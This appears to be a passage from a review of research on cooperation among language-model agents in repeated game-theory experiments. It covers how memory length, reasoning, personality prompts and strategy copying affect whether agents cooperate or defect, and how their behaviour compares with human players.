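| Game and model | No rounds shown | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B | 42% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
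| Public goods, Llama-3.3-70B | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Traveler's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 26% | 89% | 35% | 8% |
| Trust game, Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 51% | 33% | 7% |
| Trust game, Mistral-7B | 15% | 38% | 39% | 35% |

The last row is one of the 18, although cooperation fell by only three percentage points. In the prisoner's dilemma, the game closest to most of the research described so far, only GPT-OSS-20B collapsed. Mistral-7B fell from 97% to 85%, and the other five models cooperated in almost every round as long as they saw at least one past round. The same model could be steady in one game and collapse in another, so a decline doesn't simply show that a model is weak.

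A longer memory doesn't force anyone to defect, because a player can always ignore the older rounds, but these agents evidently take them into account. When the prompt includes only the last two rounds, a defection drops out after two more rounds, but when it includes the last 80, the defection stays for 80 rounds, along with any retaliation that followed. Liu and colleagues quote an agent that was shown two rounds and switched to cooperation to break a run of defections. When shown 80 rounds, the same model wrote that its partner always defected and that it had no reason to change.

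### What causes the decline?

A long prompt might simply confuse a model, whatever it contains. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the older ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. These are the cooperation rates in the trust game:

| Model | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 78 invented rounds and 2 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 7% | 97% |
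| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45% | 2% | 88% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51% | 10% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29% | 3% | 36% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 35% | 45% |

The prompt was just as long, so its content must matter. All five models also cooperated more than they did when they saw only two rounds. A long history is therefore not harmful in itself, but seems to strengthen whatever pattern it contains. This would also explain why agents that cooperate from the start can keep cooperating when they see 80 rounds. Inventing cooperation would be a risky remedy in practice because it hides what a real defector has done.

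Liu and colleagues also suspected that agents with long histories stop thinking about the future. Where cooperation persisted, the agents' written reasoning contained more words such as "long-term" and "reputation". But agents that are cooperating successfully have more reason to use such words, so the wording could be a result of cooperation rather than its cause.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained Mistral-7B further on 1,751 pieces of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds shown, cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma. The gains in the two games outside the training data show that the model had learned more than which label to choose in one game. But 98% of the forward-looking reasoning they collected ended in cooperation, although they had not selected it for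 that, so the model may have learned to favor cooperation in general rather than to look ahead. The retrained agents also played only copies of themselves, so the results don't show how the agents would fare against a defector.

Finally, Liu and colleagues told agents to give only their move, without reasoning. When shown 80 past rounds, Llama-3.3-70B then cooperated in 100% of trust game rounds, compared with 7% when it reasoned first, the largest difference they found. Across all 28 combinations at this history length, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, lower in four and the same in seven. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation still fell to 25% in the prisoner's dilemma, so reasoning often makes the decline worse, but cooperation can also decline without it.

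This comparison calls for some caution because the set-up may have differed in the runs with three rounds shown. Without reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated fully in the trust game with two rounds shown and with five, but only 61% of the time with three. Several other models' cooperation rates also jumped at exactly three rounds, to roughly their levels with reasoning.

### When players in one group remember different amounts

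Liu and colleagues also put agents with different memory lengths into the same public goods game. In a group of three GPT-OSS-20B agents, the one that saw two rounds of history contributed 38% of the time, while the two that saw 80 rounds contributed 5% of the time. All three had played the same game, so the difference came from how much of its history they could see. With Llama-4-Scout-17B, memory length made almost no difference.

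Within a group, agents that contribute less earn more. Among the GPT-OSS-20B agents, copying the higher earner would therefore mean copying the longer memory, even though the group does better when every agent has a short memory.

### Agents that can move away

A long memory might cause fewer problems for players who can move away from defectors. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) placed 100 agents on a two-dimensional plane, where they could move and play a prisoner's dilemma with anyone nearby. The agents all used Gemini 2.0 Flash, but each had its own scores for five personality traits, such as agreeableness. Each agent's prompt showed between zero and three of its most recent encounters with each neighbour.

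| Encounters shown | Cooperation with personalities | Cooperation without personalities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

Agents with no memory gathered in large cooperative clusters. When they were shown one past encounter, clusters kept forming and collapsing, and when they were shown three, the agents scattered and mostly defected. Removing the personality scores from the prompt made cooperation decline much less steeply as memory increased. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that agents with a distrustful personality start the defections that others then remember.

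In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, showing one past round greatly increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, while in this study it reduced cooperation. But the agents in this study always saw their neighbours' current moves and could respond to them even with a memory of zero, so that setting is closer to a memory of one round in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

The agents' comments about the past also became more negative as their memory grew, even in the first 30 steps. Hishiki and colleagues attribute this early trend to the model itself, because cooperation had not yet settled at a high or low level. However, half of the agents began as defectors, so a longer history contained more defections from the start, and the agents may just have been describing those defections.

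### Do newer models show the same effect?

Liu and colleagues ran each combination only three times, and with long histories the runs could differ widely. In one case, the average cooperation rate was 34% with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, which means that the agents cooperated almost fully in one run and hardly at all in the other two. The agents also played only against others running the same model. Newer models have since replaced all those in both memory studies, so the size of the decline is weak evidence about current models.

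*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same four games but had different models play each other, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. These models are newer than those in the memory studies, though they too now have successors. Payoffs were rescaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The average payoff was 0.07 in single-round games. It rose to 0.59 when the same partners played repeatedly, with an 0.8 probability of continuing after each round, and were shown the previous three rounds.

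In the prisoner's dilemma, it made little difference whether the prompt showed two, three or four rounds. This is consistent with the memory curse, because most models in that study also hardly changed in this game. Much of the decline elsewhere came with five or more rounds. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with 80 rounds on the strongest current models.

Changing partners hurt the agents far more than seeing a longer history did. When agents met someone new each round and could see that partner's past moves, the average payoff was only 0.32. When they could also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, it was 0.23. Agents cooperated more here when they saw fewer past rounds, so extra information about strangers seems to have hurt these models.

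### Do the agents behave like people?

The results on memory partly resemble those of Ma and colleagues, whose students cooperated far more when they saw one past meeting than when they saw none, and somewhat less with four than with two. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents can stand in for people by repeating the Aragón experiment with an agent in place of each student. The agents saw their neighbours' last moves and earnings and chose between "green" and "brown", so that familiar words such as "defect" wouldn't reveal which game they were playing.

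The nine models they tried cooperated at very different rates. They continued with the one closest to the students on the lattice, a version of Llama 4. Its agents also cooperated less after the early rounds and then settled down, at similar levels on both networks:

| | Students | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average cooperation, lattice | 37% | 29% |
| Average cooperation, unequal network | 41% | 31% |
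| Spread between individuals, lattice (standard deviation) | 17 points | 7 points |
| Spread between individuals, unequal network | 16 points | 15 points |

The match on the lattice is weak evidence because Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose the model because it produced that match. The similar cooperation levels on the two networks are more informative.

The agents' individual behaviour matched the students' much less well. On the lattice, the agents differed from one another far less than the students did. After a cooperative move, the agents' chance of cooperating again differed from the students' by an average of 39 percentage points with the same number of cooperating neighbours. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random made some results more humanlike but did not correct this difference.

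Agents that match the human group average for the wrong reasons may not predict how people will behave when conditions change. For instance, agents that respond differently from people to cooperating neighbours may also respond differently when they can choose their partners. The study compared agents with students who saw only the last round, so it doesn't show whether people and agents react alike to a long history.

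### Passing strategies to successors

None of the agents described so far copied a strategy. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) was an early attempt to add copying. Twelve agents each wrote a short strategy in words and then played 12 rounds of a game in which a donor gives up part of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents met more than once. Each donor saw what the recipient had last given to someone else, what that partner had given before, and so on, up to three rounds back.

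After each generation, the six agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, and the prompt asked them to modify this advice into a strategy of their own. Over ten generations, the outcome depended on the model:

- With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, donations rose substantially in three of five runs. In those runs, the first generation had given at least 50% of its resources on average. In the other two, it had given 44% and 47%.
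- With Gemini 1.5 Flash, there was no reliable increase.
- With GPT-4o, cooperation fell in all five runs, though the change was tiny in absolute terms.

Companies have since replaced all three language models several times, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest, but the way the agents copy strategies remains relevant. In earlier models of imitation, a copier reproduces a strategy exactly, apart from occasional random changes. In this experiment, each new agent rewrites the strategy it learns, and its changes need not be random. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Donations could therefore rise or fall even if the survivors were no better than the agents that dropped out.

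Researchers can separate the two effects by letting agents rewrite strategies from predecessors chosen regardless of their earnings. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes such a comparison, but in a market whose rules the agents don't know.

Memory helped cooperation in this experiment. When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, cooperation increased less with Claude and not at all with Gemini. By contrast, Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models cooperated less when they saw how a partner's earlier partners had behaved. The games and prompts also differed, so the age of the models may not explain the different results.

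### Replacing models that earn less

People who use language-model agents can also copy each other by switching to whichever model earns more. Tewolde and colleagues calculated the effect of this copying by starting with equal shares of six models and letting those with above-average payoffs become more common over 1,000 steps. The average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02 in single-round games, but rose from 0.59 to 0.99, almost full cooperation, in repeated games. As with tit-for-tat in the population of 100, agents that reciprocate can earn more than defectors overall, so copying favours them.

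In October 2026, Huynh and colleagues did a similar calculation for their five models, using pairwise comparison with β = 1. Some of these models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, are newer than any in the other studies. When the whole population was a single group of six, copying favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. At p = 0.9, groups reached the target in 47% of games when copying determined which model they used, and in 76% when each model was equally likely.

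An example shows why. Suppose five players contribute 20 units each and one contributes 18. The group misses the target by 2, and everyone loses their savings with a probability of 90%. The player who gave less can expect to keep 2.2 units and the others 2.0. Had all six given 20, each would have kept 20. The sixth player has lost almost 18 units by saving 2, but is still ahead of the others in the group, so they copy the mistake. This is the spite effect again. (At this level of risk, the game isn't strictly a social dilemma, because a player whose contribution is needed gains by making it.)

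In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, players could also compare themselves with members of successful groups. At moderate and high risk, copying then favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its fair share. A population of seven or eight players was enough to produce this change. At low risk, Qwen3-235B won in both populations. The results depended on which models took part and did not hold under weak selection.

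Larger populations may not always protect cooperation. Huynh and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Luis Celiktemel and others in which the prompts evolved. Competition between individual agents led to prompts that produced defection, whereas competition between groups kept the prompts cooperative.
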